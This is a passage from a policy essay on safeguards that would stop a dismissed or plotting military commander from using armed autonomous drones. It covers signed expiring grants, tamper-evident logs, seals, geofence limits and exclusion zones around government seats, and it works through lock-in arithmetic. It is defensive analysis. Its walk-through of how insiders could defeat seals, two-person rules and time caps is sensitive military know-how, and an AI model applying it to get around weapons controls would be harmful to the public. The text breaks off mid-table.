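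Secure boot protects the software that performs these checks. A small program fixed in the chip at the factory checks the next program's signature before running it. That program checks the one after it, and so on up to the software that reads the grant.

The Air Force requires nuclear weapon systems to use secure boot and to assume that a program has not loaded correctly until they receive confirmation that it has. If the software detects unauthorized changes to its own code while running, it must return to a safe state and stop passing on the signals that could arm or launch the weapon. A drone designer could copy all three rules.

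A log records which file went into which drone, and when. To protect it, a computer calculates a short code from each entry, called a hash, which changes if even one character of the entry changes. Each new entry includes the hash of the one before it, so anyone who alters Monday's entry also has to rewrite Tuesday's and everything after it. A commander who controls the whole log could do that, so the unit should send the latest hash to an outside office after every load. A rewritten log would not match the hash the office holds.

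The drone can also prove to the outside office what it is running, through a process called remote attestation. A protected chip hashes the drone's software and settings, signs the hashes together with a one-time challenge from the office, and sends the result. The office compares the hashes with those of the approved versions, so it doesn't have to rely on the ground crew's word. But the result covers only what the chip measured at that moment, and someone could load different software an hour later.

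### Stopping a change or finding it later

A drone that checks signatures and doesn't arm when a check fails prevents an unauthorized change from taking effect. Tamper-evident logs and seals leave a trace of the change but don't stop it, and the trace has no effect until someone who can act on it reads it.

Suppose the drones in the valley don't check signatures on their geofence files, and someone widens the boundary at 05:00, an hour before the drones are due to take off with 24-hour grants. If the drones need an outside inspector's confirmation to arm, and the inspector compares the log with the approved values at 05:30, the inspector finds the change and the drones stay disarmed. If the inspector first reads the log at 09:00, after jamming has cut the drones off, no recall signal can reach them, and they keep the wider boundary for another 21 hours.

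After the discovery at 09:00, the approver can still refuse to renew the grant until someone explains the discrepancy, which limits the damage to one day. If the inspector reads the log only once a week, the limit rises to eight days, as it does when an approver checks the commander's status weekly.

The approver should therefore not sign a renewal until the record of the previous load has arrived and matches the approved file. A missing record should count as a mismatch. Otherwise, a plotter could evade the check by not sending records.

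Real procedures sometimes put the check after the event. The US Air Force (2020), in its instruction on nuclear surety, tells personnel to check the seals on aircraft before and after any work near them, but only afterwards during an actual alert response. The exception makes sense because a nuclear bomber crew may have minutes to take off, but it means checking the seals can't keep an altered aircraft on the ground during an alert.

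*Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) proposes a much longer delay for checking compliance with a treaty ban on autonomous weapons. Altmann, a physicist who studies arms control, argues that nobody can confirm in advance that an armed drone is unable to attack autonomously, because its owner could upload different software soon after an inspection. The control station and the drone would instead each record every attack. The state would keep the records and give hashes of them to an international organization. Months later, when the information no longer mattered to the fighting, the organization would request selected records and check them against the hashes.

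*AI Verification*, a paper from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, similarly suggests hashing a system's software after an inspection so that inspectors can later check whether it has changed.

A delay of several months suits a treaty between governments that will probably still be in office when the results arrive, but it is much too long for a coup, because by then a successful plotter might control the ministry that has to hand over the records. Altmann's division of custody is still useful, because an outside body can hold hashes of every drone's settings without learning anything that would help an enemy, and the commander then can't replace the originals unnoticed.

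If drones refuse to arm, a unit under attack may lose weapons it needs, because a damaged file or a failed memory chip will ground a drone just as an altered file does. The Air Force accepts this risk for nuclear weapons. Its software manual generally treats a failure to pass on a command to arm as a reliability problem, but it treats a failure to cancel a withdrawn command as a safety problem. An army that depends on drones to hold a front line may weigh reliability and safety differently. It can ground fewer drones by checking files hours before a mission, while there is still time to load a fresh copy.

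### Clocks, keys and maintenance

An expiry time works only if the drone's clock is accurate. If someone sets the clock back a day during a 24-hour grant, the grant lasts two days, and the operation's final date also comes a day late. Accidental errors matter much less, because an ordinary quartz clock drifts by a few seconds a day at most. A geofence likewise depends on trustworthy position data.

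Drones often get the time from navigation satellites or from their ground station. An enemy can jam the satellite signal, and the commander's own staff run the ground station. A safer design has an internal clock with its own battery. Nobody on the base can set this clock back, because only a signed message from an office outside the command can correct it. The drone can also count the hours since it accepted the grant and stop attacking when either the clock or the count reaches the limit. If the battery dies and the clock loses the correct time, the drone should not arm until it receives a signed correction.

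The Air Force's software manual describes a device that could help enforce the limit. A small processor sits between a weapon's main computer and its critical functions. It only checks for a regular message from the computer, and switches those functions off if the messages stop. On a drone, a similar device could hold the timer and cut power to the weapon release when the grant ends, whatever the main computer is doing. Engineers can test such a simple device much more thoroughly than the software that flies the drone.

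The signing keys also have to stay outside the command. The drone holds only the public key, so a commander who takes the drone apart won't find anything to sign grants with. But anyone who can replace the public key in the drone can make it obey a different signer. The office should control changes to the public key as closely as it guards the signing key.

Armies already have detailed procedures for a similar job, loading the keys that encrypt military communications. According to the US Army (2020), central facilities generate many of these keys. Account managers issue them to units, and soldiers load them into radios and other equipment with a handheld device that records each transaction. For top secret keys, as for nuclear weapons, at least two authorized people must be present, and each must be able to recognize an incorrect procedure. Two people sign when a unit receives such a key,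 and the unit must report any breach of the two-person rule.

The commander can get around these procedures in several ways. The commander can modify the two-person rules in combat zones and tactical situations, which is where armed drones operate. If a commander orders an account manager to generate a key locally, the command becomes the authority that controls that key. If an enemy may have obtained a key and replacing it would be too risky, the commander can order the unit to keep using it.

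This flexibility makes sense for radios, because a unit that loses one of its two qualified people in an ambush still has to communicate, and a commander gains little from misusing the unit's own radio keys. Keys that authorize attacks need stricter rules. If a drone unit adopted the Army's procedures unchanged, a dismissed commander could declare a tactical situation, relax the two-person rule and have the unit generate its own grant key.

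Two-person control in nuclear units has a similar limit. The US Air Force says the control is meant to reduce and detect opportunities for "a lone individual" to perform an unauthorized act. It protects well against one disloyal technician, but the commander authorizes the members of each team, so a commander who is plotting can choose two people who will cooperate. For drones, at least one of the two people who load a grant should come from outside the command, and the commander should have no power to waive that requirement.

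Technicians need to open drones, replace parts and install software, so maintenance access can undo the other protections. The Air Force has an independent organization verify much of its nuclear weapon software. The program manager chooses that organization, but the Air Force's nuclear safety branch must agree that it is independent of the developers. If the verifiers find signs of sabotage, they must report them directly to the safety branch. A drone technician who finds altered software should likewise be able to report it to the approver without going through the commander.

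The US Army's key processor erases its keys if someone removes its cover. A drone could likewise respond to tampering by erasing its current grant and refusing to arm until the outside office had inspected it. False alarms would also ground drones, and the Army warns that some devices enter their tamper mode when they lose external power and their internal battery has failed. The base has physical custody of all 200 drones, and skilled technicians with enough time may get past any built-in protection, so the designer should make sure they would have to repeat the work on every drone.

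### How well seals work

A seal on a drone's maintenance hatch is cheap and is meant to show whether anyone has opened the drone, but someone can defeat a seal by opening it and then closing or replacing it without an inspector noticing. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) reports an assessment of 198 seals for the Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The researchers demonstrated 289 attacks and defeated every seal quickly, using low-tech methods available to almost anyone.

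The seals ranged from cheap, simple ones to expensive electronic ones, and organizations used many of them in critical applications. Price was a poor guide to how well a seal worked, and many low-tech seals were as hard to defeat as high-tech ones. Johnston and colleagues also found that simple changes to a seal, or to how people use it, can often make it work much better, though users almost never make them.

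The study is more than twenty years old, and current seals may be better. Its attackers were specialists who could practise, but a plotter's technicians would also have time to practise on drones in their own hangar, so a designer shouldn't count an intact seal as proof that nobody opened the hatch. The results apply only to physical seals, not to digital signatures.

Some of the better safeguards come from military procedures. The US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), since replaced, required that the people who store and account for certain seals not be the ones who install them. For one kind of missile-site maintenance, the 2020 instruction has the team confirm the seal's serial number with someone at another site when attaching the seal and again when breaking it. The team receives its seals daily and may not keep unused ones on site. These steps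 could all work for drones, provided the person at the other site doesn't report to the same commander.

### How well public logs work

Public logs of web certificates are a more recent test of tamper-evident records. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate issuer, and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates. The industry responded with Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs that anyone can search for certificates an issuer should not have signed.

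Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes a case in which the logs worked, but slowly. Cloudflare runs a public service at 1.1.1.1 that translates website names into numerical addresses. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian issuer Fina signed twelve certificates for that address without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said it had issued them for internal testing, and Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them.

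All twelve certificates were in the public logs, but no public report appeared until September 2025, more than 18 months after Fina issued the first. Zhang's *Incident Report* (2025), posted to a public mailing list on 3 September, gave details and noted that three certificates were still valid. Fina had already cancelled the other nine, some within minutes, and cancelled the last three the next day.

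Cloudflare should have noticed much sooner, since it runs one of the logs and sells customers a service that monitors them. Its system didn't raise alerts for certificates issued for IP addresses. Cloudflare also received too many alerts to review by hand, so it had not enabled them for all its own domains. When outsiders reported the problem through its official channel, staff misjudged two reports before the mailing list post reached the right team.

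A military log would have fewer readers. Strangers found the Fina certificates because anyone can search the public logs, but an army can't publish its drones' geofences. The army therefore has to assign someone to read the log. With 200 loads a day, a computer should do most of the comparison, matching each entry against the approved file and alerting a person only when the two differ.

Many web browsers also reject a certificate unless it comes with signed proof that at least two logs have recorded it. Most programs that use services like 1.1.1.1 don't require this proof, and Cloudflare called its discovery lucky because Fina had logged the certificates anyway. A drone could similarly require a signed receipt from a log outside the command before accepting a settings file. It can check the receipt without a radio link. The receipt guarantees that a record exists before launch, but not that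 anyone has read it.

### When the commander approves the values

A complete log can still record a bad decision. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying and authorizing robots, would anchor assessment records in a public blockchain, a shared log that is hard to alter. *ARC* notes that an entry can show that a record existed at a certain time and has not changed since, but not that the assessor was competent or the test valid. *AuthGuard-R* similarly warns that signing a policy does not prevent misuse if the policy is too broad.

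*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes turning a military mission plan into a signed legal document registered to the individual drone. A legal officer would review the plan, and a drone that lost contact would lose its authority at the plan's limits. Signing and registering the plan would make it hard to swap after approval. But if the approved plan lasts thirty days and covers the capital, a drone that loses contact keeps its authority throughout the capital until the thirty days end. Whether the review can prevent such broad limits depends on whether the legal officer can refuse the plan or only advise on it.

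The Air Force has a comparable rule for nuclear targeting. Under its surety instruction, targeting data from national command channels is "considered valid upon receipt" for safety design, and the weapon system must then protect it against later changes. The rule leaves the choice of target to the people who sent the data.

Suppose the dismissed commander in the valley still has the authority to approve settings and signs a file with a 30 km geofence and a 30-day expiry. Two technicians load it correctly, the drones verify their software and the signature, and an outside log records every step. All 200 drones arm, because the values match what the commander approved. They would reject the file only if it exceeded a limit that the commander can't raise, or if they also required a signature from an approver outside the command.

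## Drawing geographic limits that the commander cannot widen

Suppose an office outside the command caps the radius of every geofence at 10 km. The drones then reject a file that sets a 30 km radius, even if the commander's signature on it is valid. But the commander can still draw four 10 km circles, or put one around the parliament. To constrain a commander who is plotting against the government, the office also has to limit the number of zones, their total area and their locations.

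### From stored boundary to action at the edge

A geofence needs a stored boundary, an estimate of the drone's position, and an action for the drone to take at the edge. Fortune (2015) described how this worked on drones from DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer market. The drone found its position by GPS and compared it with a map of no-fly zones. It warned the user near a restricted area and would not fly into one.

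On many drones the operator draws the boundary. PX4's *Geofence*, a guide to a widely used open-source autopilot, explains that the operator draws any number of circles and polygons on a map, marks each as an area to stay inside or stay out of, and uploads them. The software rejects a fence that leaves out the drone's home position, which prevents an obvious mistake, but it would accept a fence around the whole country.

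The operator also chooses what the aircraft does at the boundary. The options in PX4's *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)* include warning, hovering, returning, landing and taking no action. If the operator chooses no action, the boundary has no effect. An office that signs the boundary should therefore also sign the action taken there.

A drone can't stop instantly, so it has to react before it reaches the boundary. For one class of drone, the EU regulation published by EUR-Lex (2025) requires manufacturers to state how much extra room the drone needs for position error, reaction time and the turn back. An armed drone needs another margin because its weapon can cross the boundary even if the drone doesn't. A drone 1 km inside the boundary carrying a missile with a range of 8 km can hit a building 7 km outside. The drone should therefore check the target's position as well as its own.

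A list of permitted areas is a safer starting point than a list of forbidden ones, because it keeps a drone from attacking any place that nobody has listed. If someone deletes the list, the drone can't attack at all. A drone with only a list of forbidden areas can attack everywhere else, and deleting that list lets it attack anywhere.

Forbidden areas are useful as a second limit that someone other than the commander controls. In the valley, the commander could draw the permitted area and the defence ministry could store the forbidden ones. A drone would attack only if the target were inside the commander's area and outside all of the ministry's. If the ministry had forbidden the capital, the drones would not attack anything there even if the commander drew a circle over it.

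### Why a limit on each zone is not enough

A circle of radius *r* covers an area of π*r*², so doubling the radius quadruples the area. A commander who is not allowed to double the radius can get the same area by adding three more circles of the original size.

| What the commander draws | Largest radius | Area covered |
|---|---|---|
| One circle | 10 km | 314 square km |
| One larger circle | 20 km | 1,257 square km |
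| Four separate circles | 10 km | 1,257 square km |
| 100 separate small circles | 1 km | 314 square km |
| One circle that moves 150 km in a straight line | 10 km | 3,314 square km in total |

A cap of 314 square km on the total area would stop the four circles but not the 100 small ones, which could cover ministries, broadcasters and police stations across the country, so the office has to cap the number of zones too. It should add up the zones across the whole command, because 200 drones, each with its own circle of 10 km radius, could cover almost 63,000 square km.

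Polygons create another loophole. A strip 1 km wide and 314 km long is a single zone with the same area as the original circle, but it could reach from the valley to the capital.

The last row of the table describes a fence that moves with the unit. PX4's simplest fence is a cylinder around the drone's home position, so a commander who moves the launch site also moves the fence. If the capital is 150 km away and the unit advances 30 km a day, a fence with a 10 km radius reaches the capital on the fifth day without anyone changing the radius. An army may still want a moving fence, for example to protect a convoy.

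A fixed outer boundary solves both problems. The office draws it in map coordinates and signs it, and the drones ignore any part of the commander's zones that lies outside it. But a unit that advances quickly may reach the boundary and have to wait for a new one. The office can make this less likely by leaving plenty of room on the enemy's side, while still leaving little on the side facing home.

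### Keeping the seat of government out of bounds

Limiting a geofence's area does little to protect the places a plotter most wants to attack. A circle of 1 km radius around a parliament covers about 3 square km, which any usable cap would allow. A designer can protect these places with a permanent exclusion that no field commander can lift.

In South Korea, soldiers entered the parliament on the night of 3 December 2024, after President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and ordered troops to stop lawmakers from voting it down. Police closed the National Assembly's gates at 10:50 p.m., according to an assembly official quoted by The Korea Times (2024). The defence ministry then flew in about 230 troops by helicopter, and about 50 more climbed the wall. Even so, 190 lawmakers got in and voted to end martial law.

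If the troops had also had autonomous drones, an exclusion zone over the assembly could have kept the drones from attacking lawmakers on their way in, though it would not have stopped the soldiers. It also would have failed if the president could lift it, since he gave the order to seize the assembly. One of the generals who received that order led the Capital Defense Command, which would have had a strong argument for needing its weapons to work in Seoul because its job is to defend the city.

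A manufacturer has already imposed an exclusion like this on civilian drones. After one of its drones crashed on the White House grounds in January 2015, DJI announced an update that would disable all its drones within 15.5 miles (25 km) of downtown Washington (Kedmey, 2015), an area of about 1,950 square km.

Excluding the whole of a country's territory would protect many more people, but it would also interfere with its defence.

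**Air defence at home** is the most common need. In September 2026, Italian jets working with NATO shot down a drone over Lithuania, the first downed in the country's airspace, according to the Associated Press article *EU chief von der Leyen calls for EU security mechanism* (2026). A country in that position can't ban autonomous interceptors from its skies. It could let them attack only uncrewed aircraft in flight and give them no weapon suited to ground targets. A plotter could still use them against the loyal forces' drones, but not against a crowd outside parliament.

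Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, explains that the American directive used to require people to be located with certain supervised defensive weapons so that they could shut down a malfunctioning one by hand. The 2023 version dropped that requirement. The requirement would be worth keeping around a capital, because the crew could also shut down a weapon that a plotter was misusing.

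Civil war is a harder case because a ban on attacks anywhere in the country also stops the government from using its autonomous drones to attack rebels who hold a province. An automatic exception for rebellion would defeat the ban's purpose, since a plotter can call any opponents rebels. A smaller exclusion zone around the seat of government would let a loyal army use the drones in most of the country, but it would give less protection to everyone who lives outside it.

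The most serious objection to even a small exclusion is that it could help an invader. An enemy that learns where autonomous drones may not attack has a reason to send its troops there. The army could still defend the capital with crewed weapons and with drones whose operators approve each attack. A plotter could use those too, but would need people willing to fire on parliament, and some might refuse. However, the enemy could jam the operators' links to their drones, so the exclusion would weaken the capital's defense.

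A country can reduce these drawbacks by setting different limits for different drones. It could bar the drones it sends abroad from all of its home territory except test ranges, and this would not hinder their missions. It could bar the drones it keeps for home defence from only the seat of government, and an outside office could watch them more closely.

### Who could lift the exclusion

The candidates for drawing these limits are much the same as those for approving renewals. A minister or head of state could be the plotter, and a legislature might not be able to meet during an invasion. A group of signers from different institutions is probably the best compromise.

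The exclusion has an advantage over renewals because it stays in place if nobody answers. A plotter can't open the capital to the drones by arresting the signers or cutting their communications, whereas doing the same to the renewal office would disarm loyal units. The designer can therefore require more signatures, such as four out of five, but an invader could then keep the exclusion in place by killing or isolating any two signers.

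Each decision to lift the exclusion should also be narrow and expire automatically, like an exception to the ceiling on duration. For example, the signers might open two districts for 24 hours. Otherwise, an exclusion lifted during an invasion could remain lifted years later, when a different commander wants to use the drones.

### Who controls the fence on a civilian drone

DJI's no-fly zones were the most widely used enforced geofence, and the company removed them in the United States in January 2025. DJI (2025) announced that its apps would use data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, instead of the company's own zones. Former no-fly zones became "Enhanced Warning Zones". According to PetaPixel's *DJI Gets Rid of No-Fly Zones, Users Expected to Fly Safely* (2025), the user can dismiss the warning.

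DJI said it had introduced the zones voluntarily in 2013, when there were few rules for drones. Since then, regulators had mapped restricted areas and required drones to broadcast their identity, which made it easier to catch offenders. The company also argued that the operator, not the manufacturer, is ultimately responsible for a flight. Its head of global policy said there had been "no evidence of increased risk" from similar changes in Europe a year earlier, but this was DJI's assessment of its own decision.

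Critics thought the change was reckless. Popular Science's *New DJI drone policy could fuel even more conspiracy theories* noted that operators would have one less safeguard against flying into risky areas. Hunterbrook's *CHINA’S DJI, WORLD’S LARGEST DRONE MANUFACTURER, NO LONGER BLOCKS FLIGHTS OVER AIRPORTS* warned that airports and other sensitive sites might have to buy defences against drones. Hunterbrook said its affiliated investment fund had no positions related to the article.

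Hunterbrook also pointed to a DJI drone that damaged a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles four days before the change. But DJI's zones were still in force that day, so the collision is also evidence that they could fail. A drone received new temporary zones only if it was online before the flight. An exclusion zone for armed drones has the same weakness if an army transmits it to them during a crisis, which is a good reason to load it before the drones leave the factory.

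The FAA told Hunterbrook that it "does not require geofencing from drone manufacturers", so DJI broke no rule by removing its geofence. The company had extended the fence through a software update in 2015 and removed it through another ten years later. The fence restricted ordinary users, but it lasted only as long as DJI wanted it. An army that relied on a drone manufacturer's goodwill to protect the capital would run the same risk, because the manufacturer could remove the limit.

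European law comes closer to what a designer needs, but it splits the useful features between different drones. Many light drones must have "geo-awareness", which warns the pilot about zones that national authorities have defined. Blocking entry to those zones is optional under both the regulation and CEN's *Aerospace series* (2026), the European standard for geo-awareness. If a drone does block entry, the regulation requires that the function not endanger the flight and that it inform the pilot of what it is doing. Class C6 drones, which fly at up to 50 metres a second, must have a way to stop them from leaving a set volume of airspace, but that volume is programmable.

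| Fence | Who draws it | What the drone does at the edge |
|---|---|---|
| DJI in the US, before January 2025 | DJI | Stops, though some users could get an exemption |
| DJI in the US, after the change | FAA | Warns the pilot |
| European geo-awareness | National authorities | Warns the pilot |
| European class C6 | Whoever programs the flight | Stays inside |

An armed drone's geofence would constrain its commander only if an outside authority set the boundary, as in European geo-awareness, and the drone enforced it the way class C6 drones enforce theirs. The outside boundary already exists for DJI's class-labelled drones in Europe, which have used only the official zones since January 2026, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA and DJI collaborate to improve awareness*.

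Enforcement may follow. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Drone and Counter Drone Security* (2026) promises to assess the technical conditions for geofencing that could stop "compliant drones from unintentionally entering" sensitive areas. Draft European rules would also make drones refuse to take off until someone enters a valid operator number, though DroneXL (2026) expects no changes before mid-2028 and objects that hostile operators will never register. Both proposals are mainly for careless pilots. They show that regulators can accept limits built into a drone, but they provide little evidence that those limits would stop someone with a hangar, technicians and a strong motive to remove them.

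### When a drone cannot trust its position

A drone with a perfect map can still attack in the wrong place if it misjudges its own position. Satellite signals can be jammed or misleading, and if a drone estimates its position from its own movements, the estimate becomes less certain over time. European geo-awareness rules require the drone to warn the pilot when its positioning system can't support geo-awareness. A drone that is out of contact can't give that warning, so it needs a separate rule for what to do when its positioning is unreliable.

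The simplest rule is to treat the drone's position as a circle of possible places and allow an attack only if it would be permitted from every place in the circle. If the estimated position may be off by 2 km, a permitted circle of 10 km radius shrinks to 8 km, which leaves 64% of the area, and an excluded circle of 5 km radius grows to 7 km. If the uncertainty starts at zero and grows by 1 km every ten minutes, even a drone at the centre of the original permitted circle has to stop attacking after 100 minutes. Uncertainty about the target's position requires an additional margin.

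The drone should also compare independent sources of position data and stop attacking while they differ by more than their expected error. It can keep watching in the meantime, then return or land if the problem continues. Landing may hand the drone to the enemy, and returning on a poor position estimate may take it over a town, so it should make its weapons safe before doing either. When several emergency rules apply at once, the PX4 autopilot takes the most severe action, and an armed drone could do the same.

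If drones disarm when they lose their position, an enemy can disarm them by jamming satellite signals. Better navigation equipment is a safer answer to jamming than letting drones keep attacking based on their last reliable position, as some armies will be tempted to do. A commander could abuse that exception by cutting off the drones' position data and then using them outside the fence.

### Target types and the number of attacks

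The commander who draws the geofence may also choose the targets and the number of attacks. The draft international text would have states restrict both, but these limits can constrain a plotting commander only if an outside office sets the maximums. That office can sign a list of permitted target types, which the commander may shorten but not add to.

A target list protects some people better than others. If the list contains only armoured vehicles, the drones can't attack protesters on foot, provided the recognition software works. But the loyal troops who come to stop a coup may arrive in armoured vehicles. Excluding the army's own models would help, except where the enemy uses the same ones. The office must also approve changes to the recognition software, because an update that made the drones classify buses as armoured vehicles would let them attack buses even if the list stayed the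 same.

The office can set an allowance of attacks for the whole operation, as it does with drone-hours. If the allowance is 500 and each of the 200 drones receives two attacks a day, the first day allocates 400, leaving enough for only 50 drones on the second day unless the office confirms that some of the first day's attacks went unused. But even a small allowance may be enough for a coup, since a plotter might need only a few attacks on the right buildings.

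## Calculating and testing how much lock-in each separation leaves

A few attacks take only minutes, so a designer needs to know for how many hours after a dismissal the drones could still carry them out. No army has published figures on lock-in, but simple arithmetic on the river valley example can at least show which separations shorten it and by how much.

### Lock-in with 24-hour grants

Let *D* be the length of one grant, which is 24 hours in the valley. Lock-in here is the time from the dismissal until no drone can attack. We assume for now that the drones enforce their limits perfectly.

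If the commander renews alone and stays free, the drones can keep attacking until the unit runs out of fuel, ammunition or working drones, whatever the value of *D*.

With a cap of *n* renewals, lock-in is longest if the commander is dismissed just after the first grant starts. That grant runs its full length and *n* more follow, so lock-in is at most (*n* + 1) × *D*. With 24-hour grants, a cap of five renewals allows up to 144 hours. A commander dismissed later in the operation has fewer renewals left.

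If an independent approver immediately refuses to renew, the commander has only the rest of the current grant. That is at most *D* (24 hours), and it averages *D*/2 (12 hours) if the dismissal comes at a random moment within the grant. The average is a poor guide, though, because a commander who plans to defy the government can choose when to act. One who waits for the 06:00 renewal and acts at 06:05 has almost 24 hours.

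The government can also shorten lock-in by timing the dismissal. If it dismisses the commander at 05:00 and the approver has not yet signed the next grant, lock-in is one hour. But if the approver signs the 06:00 grant two hours early, a dismissal at 04:05 leaves the drones armed for nearly 26 hours. Each hour that a message to the approver is late can also add an hour to the longest lock-in.

| Arrangement | Longest lock-in | In the valley |
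|---|---|---|
| Commander renews alone | No limit except fuel, ammunition and upkeep | No limit |
| Cap of *n* renewals | (*n* + 1) × *D* | 144 hours if *n* = 5 |
| Independent approver who refuses at once | *D* | 24 hours |
| Same approver, but ten preloaded consecutive grants | 10 × *D* | 240 hours |
| Cap of 16 hours per drone, ten waves launched in turn | 10 × 16 hours | 160 hours |

Preloading does the most damage to an otherwise good design, because refusing new requests doesn't cancel the ten days of grants already in memory.

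The last row shows how long a commander can get around a time cap that applies to each drone separately. If all 200 drones start together, they all stop after 16 hours. If the commander instead launches 20 at a time, starting each wave when the previous one runs out, at least some drones are armed at every point over 160 hours. The commander can launch the later waves only if a drone's first grant doesn't need anyone else's consent.

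### When the approver sometimes consents

Real approvers can believe a false report, miss a message or give in to pressure. Let *p* be the probability that an approver consents to an improper renewal, meaning one for a commander whom the government has dismissed. Assume that the approver decides each request independently of earlier ones and that no renewals follow a refusal.

The commander gets at least one improper renewal with probability *p*, at least two with probability *p*², and so on. The expected number of improper renewals is the sum of these probabilities, *p* + *p*² + *p*³ + … = *p*/(1 − *p*). Each renewal adds *D* hours, so the expected extra time is *D* × *p*/(1 − *p*), on top of whatever time remained on the grant at the dismissal.

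If two approvers must both consent and they decide independently, the chance that both do is the product of their separate chances, so two who each consent 90% of the time both consent 81% of the time. The table's right-hand column adds a cap that leaves the commander at most five renewals after the dismissal.

| Chance of consent to each improper renewal | Expected extra time | With at most five renewals left |
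|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 hours | 23 hours |
| 0.9 | 216 hours | 88 hours |
| 0.99 | 2,376 hours | 116 hours |
| Two independent approvers, 0.9 each | 102 hours | 67 hours |
| 1 (always consents) | No limit | 120 hours |

Raising the approver's probability of approval from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the expected extra time by eleven, from nine days to 99. Adding a second approver at 0.9 cuts the nine days to just over four. The cap makes a great deal of difference when the approver almost never refuses, but little when the approver usually refuses.

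Nobody knows the right value of *p*. Approval rates for wiretaps don't supply it, because most of those requests were probably proper.

The result also depends largely on the independence assumption, because the same average consent rate can leave different amounts of lock-in. An approver might consent to 90% of improper renewals on average for either of two reasons. The approver may be careless, with a one-in-ten chance of noticing the problem each morning, which gives the commander nine extra days on average. Or plotters may manage to capture the approver nine times out of ten, by threats, bribery or appointing a friend. A captured approver always consents, so in nine cases out of ten the renewals continue indefinitely, and in the tenth none is approved.

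A second approver helps against carelessness but not against a plotter who controls both approvers. Two officers who work in the same headquarters, read the same reports and depend on the same minister for promotion are more like one approver than two. The 102-hour figure is therefore only as reliable as the evidence that the approvers could disagree. If they can't, only a cap that neither they nor the commander can raise still limits lock-in.

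### How long a plotter needs

Whether 24 hours is short depends on how quickly coups succeed or fail. Researchers usually record when a coup happened and whether it succeeded, but seldom how many hours it took. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026), a statistical study of coup attempts, uses data on the country, year and outcome. CSP's *Coup Data Codebook 2018* (2018), the guide to another list of coups, has entries for each coup's start date and result. The best evidence on duration therefore comes from individual cases.

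Some attempts to seize power were over within hours. Kim (2026), in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, writes that martial law there lasted "only hours", and it ended about six hours after the president declared it. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, recounts how German officers tried to overthrow Hitler on 20 July 1944. The plotters' assurances were still winning over other officers in the early afternoon, but their own supporters had begun to desert by late afternoon.

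Soldiers in Niger fought forces loyal to the military government on 29 August 2026. ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger’s ruling junta* (2026) reports that the shooting started around midnight and continued until late the next day, when loyalists with Russian help retook the air base. allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) says the clashes lasted "several hours". The mutineers may have wanted something less than power, but Powell and Thyne, who maintain a widely used list of coups, have provisionally recorded the mutiny as a coup attempt.

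Other coup attempts lasted days. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, note that the Soviet plotters of 1991 deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days. In February 1936, more than a thousand soldiers occupied much of central Tokyo. Orbach writes that the army took three days to defeat them only because its generals wanted to avoid a battle there.

A 24-hour grant issued at the start would have outlasted the German and South Korean attempts and covered most or all of the fighting in Niger. In Moscow and Tokyo it would have run out while the plotters were still in place. But all five attempts failed, so they don't show how long a successful one needs.

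The political scientist Naunihal Singh explains why a coup's first hours matter so much by treating the coup as a coordination game. Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first* describes such a game as one in which everyone has a reason to do what the others are doing. Officers back the side they expect to win, whatever they think of it. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* adds that officers struggle to tell whether a coup in progress will succeed, and that choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous. Plotters therefore try to look victorious as early as possible, traditionally by seizing the main radio station.

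Orbach accepts much of this but questions how far it generalizes. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and the sample starts in 1950. In Tokyo, the emperor's order to put down the revolt was decisive, which fits badly with Singh's view that ideology and civilians hardly matter.

If Singh is even roughly right, 200 armed drones over a capital could persuade undecided officers within an hour that the plotter has won. Drones might also make coups faster than the historical cases suggest, because a drone with six hours left on its grant would carry out an order that troops might refuse. Singh argues that the Soviet plotters had more power than Boris Yeltsin's side, but called off their attack on the parliament because they were almost certain their troops would not obey.

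A 24-hour expiry time does more to stop a plotter from holding power than from seizing it. Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, a threshold they call somewhat arbitrary. The dismissed commander in the valley has 18 hours left and would need seven improper renewals to keep the drones armed for that long. If one approver decides each request independently and consents half the time, the chance of seven consents in a row is under 1%. If the approver consents 90% of the time, the chance is 48%, or 23% if a second, independent approver with the same consent rate must also agree. These odds no longer apply if the plotter spends the first day arresting or replacing the approvers.

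An expiry time might still hinder the seizure if every officer knows about it. An undecided colonel who knows that the drones will stop at 06:00 tomorrow unless someone outside the command signs has a reason to wait. A government should therefore make public that the limits exist, but not the drones' routes or boundaries. The plotter can falsely announce that the approver has signed, so the approver needs a way to deny it publicly.

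Lock-in also doesn't measure what a leader does before anyone withdraws their authority. In December 2026 a Seoul appeals court set former president Yoon's sentence at 23 years for ordering drones into Pyongyang in October 2024 to justify martial law, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). Yoon was the lawful president when he gave the order, so an approver who checked only whether he held office would have had no reason to object. Lock-in was zero because nobody had withdrawn his authority.

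### Choosing the length of a grant

If six hours can decide a coup, a designer will want grants shorter than 24 hours. The drawback is that drones stop attacking when they lose contact for longer than their grants last. The Department of Defense accepts a similar drawback in the time-and-area clause of its directive. But the directive also states that minimizing failures does not mean "never engaging targets", and an army whose drones stop attacking whenever an enemy jams them will soon look for a way around the limit.

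Suppose jamming cuts the link to the valley for six hours, starting at a random moment, and the drones renew only when a grant is about to end. A 24-hour grant has a one-in-four chance of expiring during the jamming. If it does, the drones are disarmed for three hours on average, so the average across all six-hour jammings is 45 minutes. The same reasoning gives the other rows.

| Length of grant | Longest lock-in | Chance that the grant expires during six hours of jamming | Average time disarmed |
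|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 25% | 45 minutes |
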